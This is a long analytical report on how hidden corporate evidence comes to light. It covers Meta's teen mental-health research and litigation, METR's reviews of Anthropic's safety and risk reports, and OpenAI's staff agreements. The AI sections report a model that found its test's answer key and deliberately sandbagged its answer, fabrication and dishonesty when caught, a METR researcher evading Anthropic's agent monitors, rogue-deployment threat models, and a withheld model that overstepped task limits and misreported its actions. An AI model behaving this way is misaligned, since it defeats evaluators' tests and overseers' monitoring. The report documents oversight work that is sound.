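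Raychoudhury also denied that the company had been hiding the research. In August, two senators had asked Facebook to release its studies on young people's mental health. Facebook replied with a six-page letter that did not include the studies, explaining that it kept internal research confidential to encourage frank discussion. The company had therefore kept the studies secret, though perhaps for a good reason.

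The annotated release was also selective. Facebook explained that it had chosen the two presentations at the center of the Journal's article, but the release omitted a much larger study. In February 2021 the company had surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries, according to Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and Teens*, a campaign group's summary of the leaked files. The survey found that 48 percent of teenage girls often or always compared their appearance with other people's, against 33 percent of all respondents. The finding can't be dismissed for a small sample, but it doesn't establish that Instagram caused the habit.

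Both Facebook and its critics could draw on leaked documents about Project Daisy, an experiment that hid the "like" counts teenagers had said made them anxious. Overall well-being did not change, but executives still argued for offering the option because the press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared. The test supports Facebook's view that simple fixes may not work, while the discussion shows that executives considered publicity separately from results. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, did acknowledge at the launch that the change had made little difference to how users felt.

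### Project Mercury

Many of the families, school districts and states that later sued Meta cited the leaked slides, according to Context's *How leaked Facebook documents propelled social media lawsuits*. Their lawyers then used discovery to obtain studies that Haugen had not copied.

The most important disclosure came in November 2025, in a filing by US school districts. The filing described Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to the company's documents, people who stopped for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison" (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025). The districts allege that Meta then ended the work and dismissed the findings internally as tainted.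 They also quote a researcher who wrote to colleagues that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

An experiment like Mercury is better evidence of cause than the Instagram surveys because it changes what people do instead of asking them to guess at an effect. But Mercury's volunteers knew they had quit Facebook, and those who believed it was unhealthy may have reported feeling better after a week away regardless of its real effect.

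Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped Mercury for this reason. According to LegalReader, he described it as a pilot that was designed to overcome such expectations and had failed to. His explanation is scientifically reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Meta kept the results private, since scientists can publish a pilot along with its weaknesses. The researcher's message suggests that staff disagreed about the study. Readers would need the design and data, not just a few quoted sentences, to judge who was right.

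Some reports also overstated what Mercury covered. Aaj News' *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), an early version of the story, described research into both Facebook and Instagram. The next day's version mentioned only Facebook, as does the quoted finding, so Mercury is indirect evidence about teenagers on Instagram.

The school districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, according to Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. That answer could have been true if Meta honestly considered the pilot a failure, but it would be misleading if the company had privately accepted the results.

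After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* introduces a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies that whistleblowers or lawsuits made public. Its compilers argue that social media harms teenagers. The catalogue lets readers compare methods across studies, but its contents came from leakers and plaintiffs' lawyers, and only Meta knows how many similar studies it ran.

Meta's own case is selective too. On its website, Meta points out that the share of American teenagers who had a major depressive episode fell from about 21 percent in 2021 to 15 percent in 2024, while their use of social media held steady or grew. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and a fall from such a high rate is weak evidence about Instagram.

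### The 2026 trials

Two juries ruled against Meta within a day of each other in March 2026. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a 20-year-old woman who had used their services since childhood. They awarded her $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Because the jurors were deciding what the products did to one person and what the companies owed her, their verdict cannot show how many other teenagers Instagram harmed.

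The New Mexico case bears more directly on what Meta knew. WCCB Charlotte's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* reports that the state sued under its consumer protection law, and that its investigators had posed as children online and recorded the sexual solicitations they received. Neither Meta nor a whistleblower had selected that evidence.

The New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties. It found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation (Ortutay and Yu, 2026, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*). In August a judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, mostly for treating young people. Meta said it would appeal and that the claims misrepresented the facts.

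Most of the other cases ended before a verdict. In August, Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion and to strengthen protections for children, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The deal ended a federal trial in which jurors had expected to hear from Mark Zuckerberg, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). In October, Meta settled with two more teenagers around the start of their trial, leaving only Snap as a defendant, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The size of these payments shows that Meta took the legal risk seriously, but it doesn't show that the claims were true.

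### What public officials concluded

Officials outside the courtroom have examined the safety of social media with less access to Meta's files. In 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to determine whether social media was safe enough for children, and asked companies to share more data. A year later he called for a warning label. The two positions are consistent, because a precautionary warning needs less proof than a finding of harm.

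In 2022 a British coroner reached a firmer conclusion about one girl, finding that online content had contributed in a more than minimal way to the death of Molly Russell, who died in 2017 aged 14. Meta had given the inquest records of what she had seen on Instagram. With those records, the coroner could judge whether online content had harmed her, which surveys of teenagers' opinions could not establish, but the finding applies only to her.

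### Research on young users of virtual reality

In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former Meta employees had accused the company of suppressing research on children who used its virtual reality headsets. They said company lawyers began screening such research after Haugen's leak, and edited or blocked some of it. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, testified to a Senate subcommittee that month. In written answers afterward, Sattizahn (2025) said six whistleblowers had supplied thousands of pages of documents.

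Meta called the accusation a predetermined and false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in the relevant division since 2022. That figure would be stronger evidence if Meta had also disclosed how many studies its lawyers had refused or rewritten, because a company could approve many harmless studies and still block the few that mattered.

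A separate case gave some support to the general pattern. In October 2025 a District of Columbia judge found evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers, and ruled that legal privilege did not protect the messages containing that advice. The ruling concerned access to documents, so it was not a verdict and did not settle the claims about virtual reality.

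If the employees are right, the leak made later evidence harder to interpret. Suppose that, without screening, a company with a harmful product has a damaging study in its files 80 percent of the time, and a company with a safe product 10 percent of the time. An outsider who searches the files is then 4.5 times as likely to find no damaging study if the product is safe. If lawyers at both companies stop three out of four damaging studies, the chances of finding one fall to 20 percent and 2.5 percent. A damaging study is still eight times as likely to come from the harmful company, but finding none is only about 1.2 times as likely if the product is safe, so the outsider learns almost nothing from not finding one.

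Screening can also change the wording of the studies that survive it. A lawyer would probably have stopped a headline like "We make body image issues worse", and the replacement might have been more accurate as well as less damaging. A final report can look similar whether lawyers corrected an overstatement or hid a finding, so outsiders would need the earlier drafts to tell which happened.

### How the claims fared

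The leaked slides and Facebook's annotated copies give the same percentages but differ on whom the figures describe, and Facebook was mostly right about that. The later filings conflict with Meta's account of why it stopped or withheld research, which is a harder question. The company's public statements had already been more positive than its internal files. In March 2021, Zuckerberg told Congress that the research he had seen showed social apps could benefit mental health, although a 2020 presentation to him had cited the Instagram studies.

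| Claim | What later evidence showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram worsens body image for one in three teenage girls | Only girls who had recently felt bad about their bodies answered, and fewer than 150 of them | Revised |
| 13.5 percent of British girls said Instagram worsened suicidal thoughts | The figure covered only girls who had reported such thoughts, apparently in six countries | Rejected |
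| Facebook was not hiding its research on teenagers | It had refused to give the studies to senators a month before the leak | Rejected |
| Instagram helps girls more than it hurts them on 11 of 12 problems | The claim relies on the same small, unrepresentative survey | Unresolved |
| Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health | A New Mexico jury agreed after hearing both sides; Meta plans to appeal | Upheld, subject to appeal |
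| Meta ended Project Mercury because it showed harm | Meta blames a failed pilot, and a researcher's message suggests that staff disagreed | Unresolved |
| Meta's lawyers blocked research on children in virtual reality | Six whistleblowers gave Congress documents; Meta denies it | Unresolved |

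## AI developers' safety reports and the evaluators who see the private versions

Lawyers needed years to obtain the Meta studies that Haugen had not copied, but some AI developers let an outside evaluator read the private version of a safety report within months of publishing the public one. The evaluator then publishes a review. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done this several times for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its reviews allow a rare direct comparison between what a company published and what it held back, although Anthropic could limit what METR told the public about the difference.

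### System cards and risk reports

A *system card* is a report that an AI developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests and safeguards. A *risk report* is the developer's periodic argument about how dangerous its current models are, including models used only inside the company. The developer's staff write both reports, so both are curated even where a law requires them.

Some parts of a system card are too general to check. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic answered a question about how it gathered training data by quoting its Claude 4 system card. The quoted passage lists public web pages, data from third parties and paid contractors, conversations from users who had opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself, but it gives no quantities.

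Other parts are specific and unflattering. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 listed "fabrication" and "dishonesty when caught" among the model's greatest shortcomings compared with human staff. The same discussion describes a model that found the answer key to its own test and deliberately made its answer worse, so that a perfect score would not give it away. Including these findings shows that Anthropic disclosed some bad news, but not that it disclosed the worst.

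Anthropic published its first general risk report in February 2026 and its second on August 14, covering the period to July 15. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic rates four *threat models*, which are ways its AI could contribute to a catastrophe. One is misalignment in high-stakes settings, in which a model works against its developers' intentions where the consequences could be severe. Anthropic raised that risk from "very low" to "low". Another is automated research and development (R&D), in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. Anthropic kept that risk at "low" but with less conviction, because its best tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished its newest models from one another.

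Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons of known types. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company began using filters in May 2025 to block help with such weapons, then discovered that they had not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. The February report came out during that gap, before Anthropic had noticed it. An evaluator with the private version of that report would have read the same mistake, because private access reveals only what the company knows.

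The Next Web thought this failure more serious than the new misalignment rating, which most coverage had led with. Readers of a 186-page document can easily miss the most important part. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was impressed that Anthropic had volunteered so many of its mistakes, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". METR tests that assumption for parts of the report in its reviews.

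### What METR saw and who could cut it

METR's access has ranged from one document to eleven weeks of internal data. The table covers its reviews of Anthropic's reports, an exercise with four companies, and an assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | Who could cut or block | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Drafts with and without redactions, plus further evidence in writing and conversation | Anthropic redacted its own report; METR could compare the drafts | Agreed that the risk was very low |
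| March 2026 | Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other private evidence | Anthropic redacted its own report | Reviewed the public version, then a revised draft that it expected Anthropic to publish |
| May 8, 2026 | The R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report | Private material from this review and earlier work | Anthropic chose which evidence to leave out; METR did not assess those choices | Agreed that the risk was very low, but not that the report had shown it |
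| May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Private information from each company; several weeks inside Anthropic | Companies could redact, and could leave without public notice | Fooling Anthropic's monitors would be very hard for current models |
| October 20, 2026 | The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | Only the internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review; it did neither | Best guess was that the risk was low, but the evidence was far from adequate |
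| November 5, 2026 | The R&D section of the August report | The private version and much other internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Risk was low, but models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |
| November 5, 2026 | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | Models were probably improving about twice as fast as before |

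METR has often agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticizing the arguments for them, so a reader who sees only that METR agrees the risk is low misses the criticism.

### Right conclusion, weak evidence

Anthropic's first report of this kind, in summer 2025, covered *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. It argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge what the redactions removed. METR welcomed that access but warned that its own methods would not withstand a developer trying to manipulate the review.

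In its March 2026 review, METR (2026) separated the evidence anyone could check from the evidence only it had received, which included five passages from the private version of Anthropic's report. It also reviewed Anthropic's planned revisions and committed to publishing another review if the updated public report differed in ways that affected its opinion. This matters because an endorsement of a private draft does not extend to a public text that the company can still change.

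The May review is the clearest example of a true conclusion resting on poor evidence. Anthropic argued, partly based on a survey of its own staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed, and that earlier METR research had shown how badly people answer surveys of this kind. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative, which is a serious mistake in a survey so small that a single dissenting answer can change the result.

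METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the February report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research. Such outside evidence becomes less reassuring as companies keep more models to themselves, because outsiders cannot test those models or report what they have done.

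The February report contained no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the report relied heavily on private tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to omit that material. A report without redactions can therefore still leave out much of the evidence behind it.

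### The exercise with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning that they would operate without the company's knowledge or control. METR examined the four companies between February 16 and March 16, 2026.

The companies could leave the exercise without any public notice, so the list of participants may not include every company that began. If six had started and the two with the worst results had withdrawn, the published report would have named the same four companies. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the terms would have allowed it to go undisclosed.

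METR has also admitted dropping some unflattering claims, so the published account probably makes the companies look somewhat better than METR's full evidence did. Readers can allow for that bias, but they can't tell how large it is.

In its redaction statement for the exercise, METR reported that, except where the text noted otherwise, no company had removed information that mattered to METR's conclusions. The statement depends on METR's judgment of what matters, but it is more reassuring than a company's promise that its cuts were harmless, because METR had seen the material and had no products to sell.

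A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehavior. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher defeated the monitors with modest effort. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) nevertheless judged that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and planning. That October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks on a similar test at OpenAI and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

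### The examples missing from the August report

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read only Anthropic's internal version and called their work "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or to its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

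Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could tell the public how the missing examples had changed their opinion, but not what the examples were. Readers therefore learned which way the omission had skewed the public evidence, which outsiders can almost never establish. If the missing examples had only repeated the public ones, cutting them would have shortened the report without misleading anyone.

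Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it, but it made no cuts. METR changed some wording after feedback from the company but did not change its conclusions. A company that intended to veto all criticism would be unlikely to have approved this review.

A veto can still weaken the evidence from later reviews. Suppose an honest evaluator endorses a true claim of low risk 90 percent of the time and a false one 20 percent of the time. If the company commissions one review, an endorsement is 4.5 times as likely when the claim is true. A veto does not change that ratio, because the company would have published an endorsement anyway. But if the company secretly commissions three such reviews and blocks the unfavorable ones, it will have an endorsement to publish 99.9 percent of the time when the claim is true and 49 percent of the time when it is false, so the ratio falls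 to about 2. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many reviews began, and METR's publication list cannot include a review that a company blocked.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated that assessment on the day the report came out, along with Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company was adding to its products.

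According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

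The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate but misled by leaving out the uncertainty. If an estimate of 1.97 is typically off by 0.3 in either direction, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46 percent. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but hardly to the level that "not yet" implies.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for research. A reader who had seen "seems plausible" in August could have asked then whether the models had crossed the threshold, almost three months before METR gave its answer.

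Thomas Kwa of METR, working as an outsider from public data, had already suspected a larger effect. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa calculated in July that this implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's total output. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as valuable per line as the old, and noted that colleagues at METR disagreed with the conclusion. That assumption is doubtful, since people who can produce code easily tend to write more of it for less important purposes. A researcher's output is also not the same as the company's rate of progress.

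### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its review of the August report alongside a much larger investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the investigation from August 12 to October 29. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training, headcount and staff use of AI. Anthropic also gave them forecasts for a future model and the dates when unreleased models became available to most employees.

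Those dates were valuable because companies publish dates only for models they release. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. The public models were a biased sample of what Anthropic had built, even though nobody had chosen them to mislead.

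METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR also dropped a check on computing resources. According to Brinsa, METR was confident that faster growth in computing for training did not explain the speedup, but with no separate check, that conclusion relies on the figures Anthropic supplied.

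Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range was their judgment, not a statistical margin of error.

The main published evidence was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for METR's choice of which models to include. Under other assumptions the estimate ran from 1.1, almost no change, to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate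 was 1.4.

The published data are therefore stronger evidence of some acceleration than of a doubling. METR's estimate of "about twice" also relies on evidence that readers cannot see.

Several other numbers were in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | Code merged per day at Anthropic, compared with 2021 to 2024 | Anthropic's published count |
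| 12 times | How much faster staff felt they worked with the best internal model in October | Emoji votes in informal polls on the company's chat system |
| More than 2 | A researcher's total output, from coding agents alone | Kwa's calculation from the published code count |
| 1.97 | One leading indicator of research speed | METR's calculation from the private August report |
| 1.9 | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | METR's main analysis |
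| About 2 | Improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | METR's overall judgment, using public and redacted evidence |

The figures of 12 and 2 can both be accurate. Suppose setting up experiments takes half of a project and waiting for training runs takes the other half. If AI makes the setup 12 times faster and the waiting stays the same, the project takes 54 percent of its old time, a speedup of about 1.8.

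METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. On that estimate, if the pace had doubled with AI, it would have risen by only about a fifth without it. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

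News reports changed these findings by simplifying them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, without the limit to well-specified tasks. The difference in dates was small, since METR had compared October 2026 with a period that ended a year earlier. The missing limit is important because researchers can grade well-specified tasks automatically, but much of research consists of deciding which tasks are worth doing. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, described 1.3 to 3 as the factor by which the pace could accelerate further, whereas the other accounts gave it as the range of uncertainty about the current pace.

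### How to read a redaction statement

METR opened its November assessment with a *redaction statement*, a note on whether the material Anthropic removed had mattered to the conclusions. METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and quoted the company's explanation that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that it could not clearly describe some of the cuts without revealing what they covered. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

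Readers of the November assessment, unlike readers of an ordinary press release, know that the company is withholding important evidence, and roughly what kind. The statement did not reveal which way each piece of evidence pointed. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine them.

Mowshowitz inferred that METR had published only the part of its case it could show and that the full case was stronger, which goes a little too far. Redacted evidence that persuaded most of a team may be stronger than the published data, but METR's comment about multiple interpretations suggests that it was also open to dispute. Other experts would be most useful in this situation because they might interpret the same evidence differently.

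The strength of METR's conclusion also depends on who would have wanted a different one. In the sabotage reviews, Anthropic obviously stood to benefit from a finding of low risk. Its interest in a finding about speed is mixed, because investors and governments may react in opposite ways. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly argued in September 2026 that AI was increasingly building its successors and that the industry should slow down, so the finding supported his position. Anthropic's agreement with METR is therefore weaker evidence than an admission that harmed the company would be.

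### The committee and the missing pages

On November 27, three weeks after the assessment came out, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Pip White, who leads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland. He asked for the full assessment or an explanation of each redaction by December 4, according to Faisal.

White (2026) replied on the day of the deadline that Anthropic could provide neither the full report nor the missing material. She gave the same reason for all the cuts, which was that they had removed highly commercially sensitive information that could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that the cuts made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

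Byrne (2026) replied the same day, narrowing his request to a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that a company could still show them to a committee in private. He added that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's second letter exposes a gap in White's. White's reason explains why Anthropic would not publish the material, since rivals would read it, but it applies much less to a confidential copy, unless Anthropic fears the committee would leak it. That would be a reasonable worry about a group of politicians and their staff, but White did not raise it.

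A confidential copy would also be of limited use to the public. Members of Parliament would have to interpret training data that METR's own specialists found ambiguous, and voters would have to trust the committee's judgment as they now have to trust METR's. The committee could still check whether each redacted passage contains something a rival could use, which METR's redaction statement doesn't settle.

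White's letter ended by praising the company's work with the UK government, including its AI Security Institute. In September, Ruberry (2026) had reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute for testing. The company may have had good reasons, but its decision shows that a company can choose whether a particular test takes place even when the evaluator is a public body.

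### Commercial secrets and open evidence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. These two reasons are hard to separate, because a company that wanted only to protect its profits would make the same cuts as one that sincerely believed a faster race was dangerous. Outsiders cannot work out the motive from the cuts, but they do not need to if someone Anthropic does not control can read the hidden text.

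White mentioned in her letter that Amodei had just proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Nobody could enforce such a limit without measuring how fast a company's research was progressing, and Anthropic withheld the evidence METR found most useful for measuring that. If lawmakers adopt the limit, they will have to decide who can see that evidence.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that secrecy causes a deeper problem, because a private reviewer can offer little more than an opinion until experts have argued over the raw evidence and worked out what would count as proof. Cotra pointed out that a claim can be "verified" or "audited" only if it is precise and there is an agreed way of testing it. Companies do not make structured claims about losing control of AI, and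 researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine its overseers. A good score on a behavioral test may show only that training taught the model to pass the test.

The May review supports Cotra's argument. METR and Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.6, but METR thought Anthropic's survey proved almost nothing. The public could follow this dispute only because both sides had described the survey. The November evidence is harder to debate in this way.

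Her position has the drawback that Anthropic identifies. An earlier essay, *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026), discussed a proposal that avoids it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested that the United States and China agree to regulate advanced AI together, with every researcher able to see nearly all of the others' code and experiments. Opening the files under such a deal would not put one company at a disadvantage, because its rivals would have to open theirs too. McCandlish's objection is therefore a strong argument against publication by Anthropic alone but a weak one against a rule that applied to everyone.

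### Is METR independent enough?

In his September essay, Amodei promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing, employee-like access to Anthropic, and compared the arrangement to governments placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026) answered "No" to the question in the title of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

Two of Gyges's four main objections concern METR's personal ties and its size. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a building with people who work for them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably exclude METR from this work. On size, METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

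The third objection concerns money. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Gyges also points out that Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, gave money to a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That program then gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges admits having no proof that anyone meant the money given to RAND to reach METR. Finally, METR has no authority of its own, because Anthropic can end its access at any time.

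METR's work after Gyges wrote in mid-September counts against the claim that these ties prevent criticism. In October, METR called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate. In November, it judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold, while the company was telling the public that its research had not doubled in speed. Reviewers protecting their friends would have been less likely to publish either finding.

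METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so the RAND grant is a small part of its resources if those pledges come through. It said it used the free tokens for the November work mostly to analyze data. But two and a half people for eleven weeks is a small team for a company of thousands, and a larger team might have completed the check on computing resources that was dropped.

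The objection about authority still stands. METR's critical conclusions do not show that it could force Anthropic to hand over a document, and its access in 2026 always depended on the company's consent. It also relied on Anthropic's data, and in October 2025 it had conceded that its methods would not stop a developer determined to game a review. Duflo's auditors in Gujarat also depended on the firms they examined, though METR at least takes no fee that Anthropic could withhold. An evaluator without legal powers can be honest and still be unable to discover what a company has decided not to show.

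Jurkovic and colleagues noted that METR had agreed to their review before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for independent evaluators, and expected different terms in future. For the November assessment, METR had won the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. If future agreements also let METR disclose any blocked review or refused request, readers would have a much better idea of what the company had withheld.

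### How the claims fared

| Claim | What later evidence showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of a catastrophe through automated research | METR agreed because of its own tests and other public evidence, and found Anthropic's survey inadequate | Upheld, on different evidence |
| Anthropic's February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon | Anthropic later found that its filters had missed contractors' conversations for eleven months, and revised the rating | Revised |
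| Anthropic's research had not sped up by a factor of 2 by July 2026 | The private version called exceeding 2 plausible, and one indicator gave 1.97 | Revised |
| Anthropic's monitoring was as strong as its public evidence suggested | Withheld examples led METR to think it was weaker | Revised |
| Catastrophic risk from misalignment was low in July 2026 | METR's best guess agreed, but it could not confidently rule out a higher risk | Unresolved |
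| Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026 | Published data allow anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the key evidence remains hidden | Unresolved |
| METR's ties to Anthropic would keep it from criticizing the company | Its October and November reviews criticized Anthropic's evidence and its public wording | Rejected |
| METR cannot act as a meaningful check on Anthropic | It published criticism, but Anthropic controlled its access and cut most of its key evidence | Unresolved |

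## Staff accounts, incident reports and legal demands at AI companies

METR could read Anthropic's private files only because Anthropic agreed. Some other sources don't need the AI company's permission. Employees know what happens inside, an organization that an AI agent has broken into has its own records of the attack, and some regulators can demand documents by law.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

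In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and to keep the promise secret. People who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety worries, refused and expected to give up shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the threat and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers, some with Altman's signature. OpenAI apologized and released most former employees from the promise.

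The agreements made former employees' silence weaker evidence about a company's safety. Suppose 20 people leave a company with serious safety problems, and each has a 10 percent chance of saying so publicly. The chance that nobody speaks is 12 percent, so silence would be fairly good evidence that a company has no such problems. If an agreement cuts each person's chance of speaking to 1 percent, the chance that nobody speaks rises to 82 percent, and outsiders can infer almost nothing from silence.

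In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to drop agreements that kept staff from warning the public. The next month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's contracts had also discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to do so. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited the developers it covers from using contracts to stop safety staff from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. That protection does not cover interviews with journalists.

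### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within the limits of an authorized task and the other of reporting what it had done.

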